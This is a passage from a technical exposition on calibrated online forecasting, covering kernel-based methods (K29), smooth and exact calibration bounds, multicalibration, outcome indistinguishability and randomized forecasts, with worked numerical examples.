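is small compared with the number of rounds. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the sum compares the number of wet days with the total of the forecasts. If $f$ is 1 for forecasts near 0.7 and 0 for all others, it checks calibration near 70%. If $f$ is 1 at coastal weather stations and 0 inland, it checks the forecasts for the coast.

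To prepare for several tests at once, Forecaster lists functions of this kind in a feature vector $\Phi(x,p)$ and keeps a running total of errors times features:

$$V_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(y_i-p_i)\,\Phi(x_i,p_i).$$

Skeptic's stake is the dot product of the total so far and the features of the new round, $S_t(p)=V_{t-1}\cdot\Phi(x_t,p)$. In the previous section's worked example, the features were $\Phi=(1,p)$ and $V$ was the pair $(A,B)$, so the stake was $A+Bp$. If every feature changes continuously with $p$, so does the stake, and Forecaster can find a forecast at which Skeptic cannot gain.

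### The M√T bound

Defeating this Skeptic keeps the vector $V$ short. Let $M$ be an upper limit on the length of $\Phi$. Perdomo and Recht prove by induction that

$$|V_T|\le M\sqrt T .$$

Each round adds one vector to the total, and expanding the square gives

$$|V_t|^2=|V_{t-1}|^2+2\,S_t(p_t)(y_t-p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2\,|\Phi(x_t,p_t)|^2 .$$

The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain in round $t$, which Forecaster has made zero or negative. The squared length therefore grows by no more than the last term. It starts at zero, so by induction

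$$|V_T|^2\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-p_t)^2\,|\Phi(x_t,p_t)|^2 .$$

No error exceeds 1 in absolute value and no feature vector is longer than $M$, so the right-hand side is at most $M^2T$. Taking the square root gives $|V_T| \le M\sqrt T$, which completes the proof. If the products of errors and feature vectors all pointed in the same direction, $|V_T|$ could be as large as $MT$. Dividing the bound by $T$ shows that the average of these products has length at most $M/\sqrt T$, which tends to zero.

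In the worked example, the forecasts were 0.5, 1 and 0 and the outcomes 1, 0 and 1, which left $A=0.5$ and $B=-0.75$. The squared length of $V$ is $0.25+0.5625=0.8125$. The squared errors are 0.25, 1 and 1, and the squared lengths of $(1,p)$ are 1.25, 2 and 1, so the bound is

$$0.25\times1.25+1\times2+1\times1=3.3125 .$$

The difference between the two numbers is $-2.5$, exactly twice Skeptic's total gain of $-1.25$ over the three rounds.

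The bound extends to every test that is a weighted combination of the features, $f(x,p)=v\cdot\Phi(x,p)$ for a fixed vector $v$. The weighted sum of errors for such a test is $v\cdot V_T$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the sum is at most $|v|\,M\sqrt T$.

The guarantee covers only tests that are combinations of the features. With $\Phi=(1,p)$, these are the functions $a+bp$, and the following forecasts pass all of them.

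| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 35 | +10 |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | −20 |
| 75% | 100 | 85 | +10 |

The errors add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by their forecasts, since $2.5-10+7.5=0$. Yet it rained on only 30% of the days with a 50% forecast. A third feature, such as a bump centered on 0.5, would detect the problem.

Sometimes a weak test is enough. In *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting*, Noarov and Roth (2026) test the errors against a class of simple prediction rules that use only the context, and against the forecast itself. They call the second condition self-orthogonality. The forecasts in the table satisfy it, although they are badly calibrated. Noarov and Roth chose it over calibration because no forecaster can guarantee calibration as quickly as their method requires. Self-orthogonality is enough for their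 goal of matching the Brier score of the best combination of the simple rules.

### From features to kernels

A bump at 0.5 would still miss an error at 0.6, and a long list of bumps makes a long vector. Forecaster can avoid writing out the vector, because the stake depends on the features only through dot products:

$$S_t(p)=\sum_{i<t}K\bigl((x_t,p),(x_i,p_i)\bigr)(y_i-p_i),\qquad K(z,z')=\Phi(z)\cdot\Phi(z').$$

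Here $z$ stands for a context-forecast pair. This is K29 with a kernel that compares contexts as well as forecasts. The designer can choose the kernel directly, without specifying features. A function $K$ is a valid kernel if it is symmetric and $\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\lambda_jK(z_i,z_j)\ge 0$ for all points $z_i$ and real numbers $\lambda_i$. Every such function is the dot product of some feature vectors, possibly infinitely long ones.

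The tests that a kernel covers form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Roughly, these are the functions $h(z)=v\cdot\Phi(z)$ for which $v$ has finite length. The norm $\|h\|$ is the length of the shortest $v$ that produces $h$. The induction works as before, with $K(z,z)$ in place of $|\Phi(z)|^2$. If $K$ is continuous in the forecast, K29 guarantees for every $h$ in the space that

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t\le T}(y_t-p_t)\,h(z_t)\Bigr|\;\le\;\|h\|\,\Bigl(\sum_{t\le T}K(z_t,z_t)\,(y_t-p_t)^2\Bigr)^{1/2},\qquad z_t=(x_t,p_t).$$

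The space contains infinitely many tests, but the bound for each test depends on its norm rather than on the number of tests. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, interpret this norm as a measure of the test's complexity. Simple tests have small norms and therefore tight bounds. The forecaster does not need to know the norms, since the algorithm runs on the kernel and the norms are used only to state its properties, as Vovk explains in his 2006 lecture. Deriving one from the other can be difficult.

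Vovk, in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, improves the bound with a small change to the stake. His variant, K29\*, adds the term $\tfrac12K(z,z)(1-2p)$, which is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, and so pulls the forecast towards 0.5. The proof uses an identity that holds for both outcomes:

$$(y-p)^2=p(1-p)+(1-2p)(y-p).$$

Substituting it into the expansion of $|V_t|^2$ splits the last term in two. The part with $(1-2p)(y-p)$ joins the middle term, where the new stake accounts for it, and only $p(1-p)K(z,z)$ remains. The bound for K29\* therefore has $p_t(1-p_t)$ where the bound for K29 has $(y_t-p_t)^2$. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most a quarter, this halves the worst case, from $\|h\|M\sqrt T$ to $\tfrac12\|h\|M\sqrt T$. When the event is rare and all forecasts are close to 1%, the factor falls further, from one half to about one tenth.

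Vovk also shows that no method can improve on this inequality. His proof is geometric, but averaging gives the same result. If the outcomes $y=1$ and $y=0$ have weights $p$ and $1-p$, then $y-p$ averages zero and $(y-p)^2$ averages $p(1-p)$, so $|V|^2$ grows by $p(1-p)K(z,z)$ on average. At least one outcome therefore makes it grow by at least that much, and Reality can choose that outcome in every round.

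### Tests of the forecast: smooth calibration

Calibration requires tests that depend on the forecast alone. Kakade and Foster's deterministic method covers those that change gradually, and the smooth calibration error takes the worst of them:

$$\max_{f}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)\right|,$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ that never change by more than the forecast does. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) Vovk handles all of them with a single kernel. He measures a function $f$ by its Fermi–Sobolev norm,

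$$\|f\|^2=\left(\int_0^1f(p)\,dp\right)^2+\int_0^1f'(p)^2\,dp ,$$

which is large if the function has a large average or steep slopes. The corresponding kernel is

$$K(p,p')=\tfrac12\min(p,p')^2+\tfrac12\min(1-p,1-p')^2+\tfrac56 .$$

The kernel's largest value is $\tfrac12+\tfrac56=\tfrac43$, when both forecasts are 0 or both are 1, so $M^2=\tfrac43$. The functions in the definition of smooth calibration have averages and slopes no greater than 1, so their squared norm is at most 2. The kernel bound then limits the smooth calibration error of K29 to $\sqrt{8T/3}$, or about $1.63\sqrt T$. For K29\* the limit is half as large. Over 10,000 rounds these limits are 163 and 82, or 0.016 and 0.008 per round.

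Most people would instead check a forecaster by taking all the forecasts between, say, 65% and 75% and counting the wet days. A test for this bin has weight 1 inside and 0 outside, with a ramp at each edge to keep it continuous. If each ramp extends $\epsilon$ to either side of its edge, the integral of the test is the width of the bin, 0.1, and its slope on the ramps is $\pm 1/(2\epsilon)$, so the squared norm is $1/\epsilon+0.01$. The table shows the resulting guarantees for a million rounds, if the weights in the bin add up to 100,000.

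| $\epsilon$ | Norm | Largest average error in the bin, K29 | Same, K29\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.0 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 36.5 points | 18.3 points |

Sharper tests have larger norms, which weaken the guarantee. Making the ramps 40 times narrower raises the norm more than sixfold, and the guarantee in the last row is almost useless even after a million forecasts. With a perfectly sharp edge, the norm is infinite and there is no bound. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller. Still, the bound is useful only for bins with many more than $\sqrt T$ forecasts.

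Vovk shows that K29\* with the Gaussian kernel of the original K29, whatever its width, makes the average weighted error tend to zero for every continuous test of forecast and context, provided that the contexts come from a bounded region such as a cube. He finds this "somewhat counterintuitive", since a wide kernel hardly distinguishes nearby forecasts. The theorem gives no bound on how many rounds are needed to bring the error close to zero, because a continuous test may lie outside the kernel's space, and the functions inside the space that approximate it can have very large norms.

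### Tests of the context: resolution

In the first section's alternating climate, where the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated but has no resolution. Vovk uses the same sequence to explain why tests should also depend on the context. The errors alternate between $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. A test that depends only on the forecast gives every round the same weight, $f(0.5)$, so the weighted sum of the errors is always either zero or $\tfrac12f(0.5)$, and the constant forecast passes.

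If the context includes the parity of the round, with $x=1$ in odd rounds and $x=-1$ in even ones, the test $f(x,p)=x$ turns every error into $+\tfrac12$, and the sum grows to $T/2$. A forecaster who uses the features $(1,x)$ has $M=\sqrt2$, which limits the sum to $\sqrt{2T}$. The constant forecast's sum exceeds this limit from round 9 onwards, so the method cannot produce that forecast in every round.

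With these features the kernel is $1+xx'$, which equals 2 for two rounds of the same parity and 0 otherwise. Forecaster therefore ignores odd rounds when forecasting even ones, and vice versa. Suppose the first forecast for each parity is 0.5. The first odd round leaves an error of $+\tfrac12$ and the first even round an error of $-\tfrac12$. In round 3 the stake is positive for every possible forecast, so Forecaster announces 1. In round 4 it is negative for every possible forecast, so Forecaster announces 0. These forecasts and all later ones are correct.

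Vovk says forecasts have good resolution if their average error is close to zero among rounds with similar contexts. If the average outcome differs between contexts, the average forecast must then differ too. Noarov and Roth use the current term, multiaccuracy, for passing a class of tests that depend only on the context. As with the overall average in the previous section, the stake for these tests does not depend on $p$, so Forecaster announces only 0 or 1 unless the stake is zero. If the outcomes had no pattern, the forecaster with the features $(1,x)$ would repeat the last outcome of the same parity.

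Testing calibration and resolution separately is also not enough. Suppose a service makes 100 forecasts of each kind in the table below, where each entry is the number of wet days.

| | Forecast 30% | Forecast 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Odd days | 40 | 60 |
| Even days | 20 | 80 |

It rains on 60 of the 200 days with a 30% forecast and on 140 of the 200 days with a 70% forecast, so the forecasts are calibrated. They also pass the resolution tests, because the forecasts for odd days add up to 100, the number of wet odd days, and the same is true for even days. But the number of wet days is off by ten for each combination of odd or even day and forecast. Detecting this requires a test that depends on both context and forecast, such as one that gives weight only to odd days with a forecast near 30%.

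### Groups: multicalibration

Multicalibration is the best-known requirement of this joint kind. It asks for calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and a case may belong to several groups at once, such as coastal stations, mountain stations and winter days. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives the definition now in use. A group is a function $g(x,p)$ with values between 0 and 1 that states how far a case belongs to it. For each forecast value $v$, add up the errors in the group, then add the sizes of these sums over all the values that Forecaster used:

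$$\mathrm{Err}_T(g)=\sum_v\left|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}g(x_t,p_t)(y_t-p_t)\right| .$$

The multicalibration error is the largest $\mathrm{Err}_T(g)$ over all groups in the collection. If the collection has only one group, which contains every case, this is the binned calibration error.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration in 2018. Their groups depended only on the context, and each case was either in a group or not. Later papers allowed partial membership and groups that depend on the forecast. Testing forecasts on many subsequences is an older idea, and Vovk's kernel bound, published in 2007, is also older.

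K29 can guarantee a smooth version, in which gradual tests replace the exact forecast values. (Exact values need randomized forecasts, the subject of the next section.) For groups that depend only on the context, multiply the Fermi–Sobolev kernel by a sum over the groups:

$$K\bigl((x,p),(x',p')\bigr)=\Bigl(\sum_g g(x)\,g(x')\Bigr)K_{\mathrm{FS}}(p,p').$$

If each case is either fully in a group or not in it at all, the sum counts the groups that the two cases share. An error at a coastal station in winter then has the most influence on later forecasts for the coast in winter, less on forecasts for the coast in summer, and none on forecasts for an inland station in summer. If no case belongs to more than $m$ groups, $M^2$ is at most $\tfrac43m$, and the smooth calibration error within every group is at most $\sqrt{8mT/3}$.

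This bound depends on how much the groups overlap, not on how many there are. If they do not overlap, Forecaster is in effect running a separate copy of K29 for each group. If a case can belong to ten groups, the bound rises from $1.63\sqrt T$ to $5.2\sqrt T$. Dwork and colleagues warn that their guarantee can worsen with the number of arbitrary yes-or-no groups. Other algorithms handle many groups better, with errors that grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups.

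Small groups benefit least from the guarantee. After 100,000 rounds with ten overlapping groups, the bound on each group's total error is 1,633. A group with 1,000 cases cannot have a total error above 1,000, whatever the forecasts, so the bound adds nothing for that group.

### Adding kernels

Joining two feature vectors end to end adds their kernels, so Forecaster can obtain several guarantees by running K29 once with a sum of kernels. Perdomo and Recht give the example

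$$K\bigl((x,p),(x',p')\bigr)=1+pp'+x\cdot x'+K_{\mathrm{FS}}(p,p').$$

The first three terms supply the features $1$, $p$ and $x$, which Forecaster needs to compete with linear prediction rules on the Brier score. The last term supplies smooth calibration. Replacing $x\cdot x'$ with a Gaussian kernel on the contexts would extend the comparison from linear rules to smooth ones.

Each addition loosens the other guarantees, because it makes the feature vector longer. If no context vector is longer than 1, the sum has $M^2=1+1+1+\tfrac43=\tfrac{13}{3}$. The K29 bound on the smooth calibration error is then $2.94\sqrt T$, compared with $1.63\sqrt T$ for the Fermi–Sobolev kernel alone. (Perdomo and Recht print smaller constants for the two cases, 2 and $\sqrt2$, but their own kernel bound yields only the larger ones.)

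The designer can weight the kernels to control how much the bound rises for each set of tests. Suppose two kernels each have $M=1$. If they are added with equal weights, the bound for each set of tests rises by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the first kernel has nine times the weight of the second, the bound for its tests rises by only about 5%, but the bound for the others more than triples.

Multiplying kernels gives tests that are products of the original ones, as in the kernel for groups. Dwork and colleagues use both operations to forecast which members of a professional network will connect. The context is a pair of people and the whole network at that moment. Their kernels cover tests for every pair of demographic groups, the number of contacts two people share, and the shape of the network around them. They can also include any bounded function specified in advance, such as the output of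 a neural network the platform already uses.

### Outcome indistinguishability

We have used tests to weight errors, but a test can also be an attempt to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Suppose an analyst has two records with the same contexts and forecasts. The first contains the real outcomes, and the second contains simulated outcomes, where the outcome in round $t$ is 1 with probability $p_t$. The analyst scores each round with a function $f(x,p,y)$ and compares the average scores of the two records. If no function in a given class shows a clear difference, the forecasts are outcome indistinguishable for that class.

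According to *Defensive Generation* (2026), Dwork and other colleagues first defined this property in 2021 for yes-or-no outcomes and data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and Recht prove a version for arbitrary sequences.

**Lemma.** Suppose that $|V_T|\le C\sqrt T$, and that $f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0)=v\cdot\Phi(x,p)$ for a fixed vector $v$. Let $\tilde y_t$ be 1 with probability $p_t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

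$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(x_t,p_t,y_t)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\,f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\right|\le\frac{C\,|v|}{\sqrt T}.$$

**Proof.** Write $d(x,p)$ for the difference $f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0)$. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1,

$$f(x,p,y)=f(x,p,0)+y\,d(x,p).$$

The simulated outcome has expected value $p$, so the expected score is $f(x,p,0)+p\,d(x,p)$. Subtracting this from the actual score leaves $(y-p)\,d(x,p)$, a forecast error weighted by a test. These terms sum over all rounds to $v\cdot V_T$, whose absolute value is at most $|v|\,C\sqrt T$. Dividing by $T$ completes the proof.

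For K29, $C$ is the $M in the earlier bound. Conversely, any weighting of errors $g(x,p)$ corresponds to the score $y\,g(x,p)$, so the two kinds of test are equivalent.

The Brier score shows how much the guarantee depends on the class. With $f=(y-p)^2$, the difference $d$ is $1-2p$. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who repeats the last outcome has a squared error of 1 in every round after the first. These forecasts are all 0 or 1, so outcomes drawn from them would always match them, and the squared error would be 0. An analyst can tell the two records apart by their Brier scores but not by the frequency of rain. Adding $p$ to the features rules out such forecasts. With $\Phi=(1,p)$, $M$ is $\sqrt2$ and $v=(1,-2)$ has length $\sqrt5$, so the Brier score must come within $\sqrt{10/T}$ of the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is the value the forecasts imply.

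When Perdomo and Recht write that one can treat the outcomes "as if" they came from the forecasts, they mean that these averages agree. The outcomes need not be random, and an adversary may have chosen them all. The forecasts need not be the true probabilities, if those exist. The outcomes may not even look like draws from the forecasts. In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, for example, no outcome repeats the one before it, whereas draws from a constant forecast of 0.5 would do so about half the time. A test can detect this difference only if the context includes the previous outcome or something equivalent, such as whether the round number is odd or even.

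Dwork and colleagues connect the property with the view that a theory is valid as long as attempts to falsify it fail. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities typically has a total error of order $\sqrt T$, as with the coin tosses in the previous section, so an analyst cannot reject other forecasts merely because their errors are of that size. Vovk points out that in the long run the total error under the true probabilities will eventually exceed any fixed multiple of $\sqrt T$, by the law of the iterated logarithm, unless those probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1. K29\* with a constant feature always keeps the total error at or below $\tfrac12\sqrt T$. Vovk has little doubt that the true probabilities would be more useful, so they must be better in some other respect, but he leaves open which.

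## Exact calibration: why it needs randomness and more rounds

Smooth calibration lets errors at nearby forecasts cancel. The binned calibration error does not, because it sums the absolute value of the total error at each exact value that Forecaster used. Each value $v$ has its own test, with weight 1 at $v$ and 0 everywhere else. These tests are discontinuous, so the root-finding proof does not cover them, and no deterministic method can pass them on every sequence.

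### Dawid's counterexample

Reality can again choose rain after every forecast below 0.5 and a dry day after every forecast of 0.5 or more, which makes each forecast wrong by at least one half. The errors are all positive for forecasts below 0.5 and all negative for the rest, so errors at the same forecast value never offset each other. The binned calibration error is therefore at least $T/2$. Merging the bins into two, one for forecasts below 0.5 and one for the rest, leaves the total unchanged.

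Vovk and Shafer (2005) show in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* how fast Skeptic can profit from this. With capital $K$, Skeptic buys $K/(1-p)$ tickets when the forecast $p$ is below 0.5 and sells $K/p$ tickets otherwise. Skeptic risks at most $K$ on either bet and wins exactly $K$, so the capital doubles every round and exceeds a million times its starting value after 20 rounds.

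Reality can do this without seeing the forecasts. A deterministic rule determines each forecast from the earlier outcomes, so anyone who has the rule can write down the whole sequence in advance. Laplace's rule, which forecasts $(k+1)/(t+1)$ in round $t$ after $k$ wet days, is a simple example.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
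| Outcome | dry | rain | dry | rain | dry | rain |

Weather that simply alternates between dry and wet days forever defeats Laplace's rule. It is dry whenever the forecast is 50% and wet whenever the forecast is lower.

Philip Dawid used this kind of sequence in 1985 to prove that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on all sequences. The statistician David Oakes published a related result that year in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. A Bayesian who starts with a prior distribution over weather sequences and updates it every day follows a deterministic rule, so the Bayesian's forecasts are also miscalibrated on some sequence. Vovk and Shafer trace the basic argument back at least to a 1963 essay by the philosopher Hilary Putnam on Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

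### Why gradual tests miss it

K29 passes its own tests even against this Reality. With the Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma=0.01$ and a first forecast of 0.5, it produces the forecasts 0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.438, 0.469, 0.485, 0.496 and 0.512. These approach 0.5, as the kernel bound guarantees.

Take the test $f(p)=0.5-p$. It is positive below 0.5, where all the errors are positive, and negative above 0.5, where they are all negative. Every error is at least one half in size, so the weighted sum of errors is at least $\tfrac12\sum_t|p_t-0.5|$. The Fermi–Sobolev norm of $f$ is 1, so K29 with the Fermi–Sobolev kernel keeps the same sum below $\sqrt{4T/3}$. Combining the two gives

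$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|p_t-0.5|\le\frac{2.31}{\sqrt T} .$$

After 10,000 rounds, the forecasts are on average within 2.3 percentage points of 50%, and it rains on about half of the days. A gradual test gives nearly the same weight to 49.9% as to 50.1%, so the errors on the two sides of 50% cancel. Only a test that jumps at 50% can separate the two sides.

Vovk and Shafer suggest that it may be unreasonable to expect Forecaster to withstand such precise collaboration between Skeptic and Reality. Still, the failure could matter to someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50%, because they would carry it on every dry day and never have it on a wet one.

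### Randomized forecasts

Reality's strategy depends on knowing which side of 0.5 the forecast is on. Forecaster can hide this by drawing the forecast at random. In each round, Forecaster chooses a probability distribution over forecasts, then Reality picks the outcome before seeing which forecast Forecaster drew. Reality may know the distribution and all earlier draws.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes in this way can be calibrated on every sequence. They showed how to keep the expected binned calibration error to the order of $T^{2/3}$, so the average error per round goes to zero as $T$ grows. Many simpler proofs followed, and one of the simplest is in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021), whose method randomizes only between two neighboring values.

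Forecaster uses the grid $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$ and keeps a running gap $G(c)$ for each grid point $c$. This gap is the number of wet days with forecast $c$ minus $c$ times the number of days with that forecast. If it rained on 11 of the 20 days with a 40% forecast and on 14 of the 30 days with a 50% forecast, the gaps are $11-8=+3$ and $14-15=-1$.

If some grid point has a gap of zero, Forecaster announces that point. Otherwise the gap at 0 is positive, because there cannot be fewer than zero wet days, and the gap at 1 is negative. So there must be a grid point $c_1$ with a positive gap where the next point, $c_2$, has a negative gap. Forecaster chooses between these two points with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps. In the example, Forecaster announces 40% with probability $\tfrac14$ and 50% with probability $\tfrac34$.

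The gaps act as Skeptic's stakes. Skeptic buys 3 tickets at a price of 0.4 and sells 1 at a price of 0.5, so the expected gain is

$$\tfrac14\cdot3\cdot0.6-\tfrac34\cdot1\cdot0.5=0.075\quad\text{if it rains,}$$

$$-\tfrac14\cdot3\cdot0.4+\tfrac34\cdot1\cdot0.5=0.075\quad\text{if it is dry.}$$

The two are equal because the expected number of tickets is zero. The remainder is the expected purchase at $c_1$, here $\tfrac14\cdot3$, times the distance between the two prices, so a finer grid shrinks it. Foster and Hart show that the average calibration error falls to the order of $1/\sqrt N$ in the long run, and that a variant based on average errors instead of total gaps reduces it to $1/(2N)$.

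The draw must stay secret until Reality has chosen the outcome, because otherwise Reality could use Dawid's strategy again. Smoothly calibrated forecasts can be announced before the outcome is chosen, a property that Foster and Hart call leakiness. The difference hardly matters for rain, because the weather does not respond to forecasts. It matters more for forecasts of what people will do, if those people can read them first.

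### Passing any battery of tests

Foster and Vohra's theorem concerns calibration, but the same idea works against any betting strategy. Vovk and Shafer prove this with von Neumann's minimax theorem.

Fix a round and a stake function $S$, which must be bounded but may jump anywhere. Imagine that Forecaster and Reality move simultaneously and that Reality collects Skeptic's gain, $S(p)(y-p)$. Suppose first that Reality has to reveal its strategy, which is to choose rain with probability $q$. Forecaster replies with $p=q$, and the expected gain is

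$$S(q)(q-q)=0 .$$

The minimax theorem guarantees that, in a game with finitely many moves, a player who may randomize can do as well by committing to a strategy first as by replying to the opponent's strategy. So even without knowing $q$, Forecaster has a distribution over forecasts that keeps the expected gain at or below zero for both outcomes.

The interval from 0 to 1 has infinitely many points, so Forecaster chooses from a fine grid and replies to $q$ with a nearby grid point. This causes a small loss, but Forecaster can make the grid fine enough to keep the loss in round $t$ below $\epsilon/2^t$. The total loss over all rounds is then less than $\epsilon$.

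Forecaster can pass many tests, even an infinite list of them, by defeating a single strategy that divides Skeptic's capital among the tests, as in the proof of the law of large numbers. This also covers laws beyond calibration, such as the law of the iterated logarithm. Vovk and Shafer warn against overstating the importance of this, because a test that starts with a tiny share of the capital takes a long time to make a visible difference.

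Unlike in the deterministic theorem, Skeptic can win some rounds by luck. Vovk and Shafer account for this with a fourth player, Random Number Generator, who draws the forecasts. Forecaster bets on these draws at the odds given by the announced distributions, starting with a capital of 1. If $F_t$ is Forecaster's capital, there is a strategy that ensures

$$K_t\le(1+\epsilon)F_t$$

in every round. If Skeptic grows rich, so does Forecaster, at the expense of Random Number Generator. By Ville's inequality, a sound random number generator lets $F_t$ reach 100 with a probability of at most 1%. The probability that Skeptic ever multiplies the initial capital by more than $100(1+\epsilon)$ is therefore no higher, whatever Reality does.

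Vovk later derived the randomized result from the continuous one. If a stake function jumps, he replaces its value at each point with a weighted average of its values at nearby points, which makes it continuous. The deterministic theorem gives a safe forecast for the averaged function, and Forecaster then picks one of the points near that forecast at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, two points are enough, and they can be as close together as Forecaster likes.

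### How fine the forecasts must be

The grids in Vovk and Shafer's proof become finer in every round. They must become arbitrarily fine, because V'yugin (2008) proves in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that Reality can defeat even a randomizing Forecaster if the possible forecasts always stay at least some fixed distance $\Delta$ apart.

Forecasts up to 0.5 count as low and all others as high. Reality looks at the distribution and chooses a dry day if the high forecasts have more than half of the probability, and rain otherwise. When it rains, every low forecast misses by at least $\Delta$ more than every high one, and the low forecasts have at least half of the probability, so the expected error is at least $\Delta/2$ higher on the low side than on the high side. On dry days the errors are negative and larger in size for the high forecasts, which have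 more than half of the probability, so the expected error on the low side is again higher by at least $\Delta/2$, and this difference accumulates from day to day.

The gap between the two totals grows by an average of at least $\Delta/2$ per round, so at least one of them has an average error of at least $\Delta/4$ in size. For a service that announces whole percentages, $\Delta$ is 0.01 and this minimum is 0.0025. The error is small but never goes away, and a Skeptic who bets on it becomes infinitely rich. The errors on the two sides add up to at least $\Delta/2$, which is $1/(2N)$ on a grid with steps of $1/N$. Foster and Hart's variant achieves exactly this total.

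### Rounding a smooth forecast

A finer grid has its own drawback, because it spreads the rounds over more values and leaves fewer at each. The trade-off is easiest to see in a method that goes back to Kakade and Foster, in which Forecaster computes a smoothly calibrated forecast and then rounds it at random to one of the neighboring grid points.

The probabilities are such that the rounded forecast equals the original one on average. With steps of 0.05, Forecaster rounds 0.89 to 0.90 with probability 0.8 and to 0.85 with probability 0.2, since $0.8\times0.90+0.2\times0.85=0.89$. (Perdomo and Recht print the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would give an average of 0.86.)

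Let the grid have steps of $1/m$. The probability that Forecaster rounds $p$ to the grid point $c$ is

$$w_c(p)=\max\bigl(0,\;1-m|p-c|\bigr),$$

which falls in a straight line from 1 at $c$ to 0 at the neighboring points. On average, a sharp test of the announced forecast is therefore a gradual test of the unrounded one, and K29 can handle gradual tests.

Forecaster runs K29 with the $m+1$ functions $w_c$ as features. For any $p$ they are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the feature vector has length at most 1, and the bound from the previous section gives $|V_T|\le\sqrt T$. Each component of $V_T$ is the expected error at one grid point before the shift caused by rounding. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the $m+1$ components add up to at most $\sqrt{m+1}\,|V_T|$, so the first part of the binned calibration error is at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T}$.

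Rounding adds two more parts. The actual draws differ from their averages, which contributes at most $\sqrt{(m+1)T/2}$ in expectation. The announced forecast also differs from the unrounded one, by at most $1/(2m)$ on average, which contributes at most $T/(2m)$. Altogether,

$$\text{expected binned calibration error}\;\le\;1.71\sqrt{(m+1)T}+\frac{T}{2m} .$$

The table divides this bound by $T$ for a million rounds.

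| Grid step | First term | Second term | Bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.0005 | 0.055 |

The rounding shift dominates on the coarse grid, while on the fine grid each value has too few rounds for its errors to average out. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when $\sqrt{mT}=T/m$, so $m=T^{1/3}$ and both terms are of order $T^{2/3}$.

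Perdomo and Recht use the Fermi–Sobolev kernel instead of the triangular features. Their bound is also of order $T^{2/3}$, but it applies to each grid value separately. Summing it over $T^{1/3}$ values would give a total of order $T$, which is no guarantee.

### The price in rounds

For smooth calibration, K29 needs no randomness and has a total error of order $\sqrt T$. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no method can improve on that order. The best earlier lower bound was $T^{1/3}$.

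Ignoring constants, the average error per round after $T$ rounds is $T^{-1/2}$ for smooth calibration and $T^{-1/3}$ for exact calibration by rounding. To bring this error down to $\epsilon$, Forecaster therefore needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds for smooth calibration and $1/\epsilon^3$ for exact calibration.

| Average error | Smooth calibration | Exact calibration by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 rounds | 8,000 rounds |
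| 0.01 | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |

At one forecast a day, the last row corresponds to 27 years or about 2,700 years. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence, so errors in practice may shrink much faster.

### The search for the best rate

For more than two decades, nobody knew whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible rate for exact calibration. The only known lower bound was $\sqrt T$, which comes from fair coin tosses.

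One reason to expect $T^{2/3}$ is that even a forecaster who knew the true chance of rain every day would get that rate by rounding the chance to a grid. If the grid has $m$ values, used equally often, each value has $T/m$ rounds and a random error of about $\sqrt{T/m}$. These errors add up to about $\sqrt{mT}$, and rounding adds $T/m$, which is the same trade-off as before.

Such a forecaster can do better by sometimes announcing a probability other than the true one. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and the true chance today is 50%. Announcing 60% again has an expected error of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which offsets part of the excess. How much error can a forecaster remove this way when Reality tries to prevent it?

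Qiao and Valiant turned this into a board game in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (2020). The board is a row of cells representing forecast values from low to high. In each round, one player points to an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus represents an excess of wet days at that value, and a minus represents a shortage. Each new sign removes every minus to its left and every plus to its right, because a dishonest forecast could now cancel those errors. The first player tries to keep as many signs as possible on the board. Qiao and Valiant used a good strategy for that player to derive a lower bound of order $T^{0.528}$, the first to exceed $\sqrt T$.

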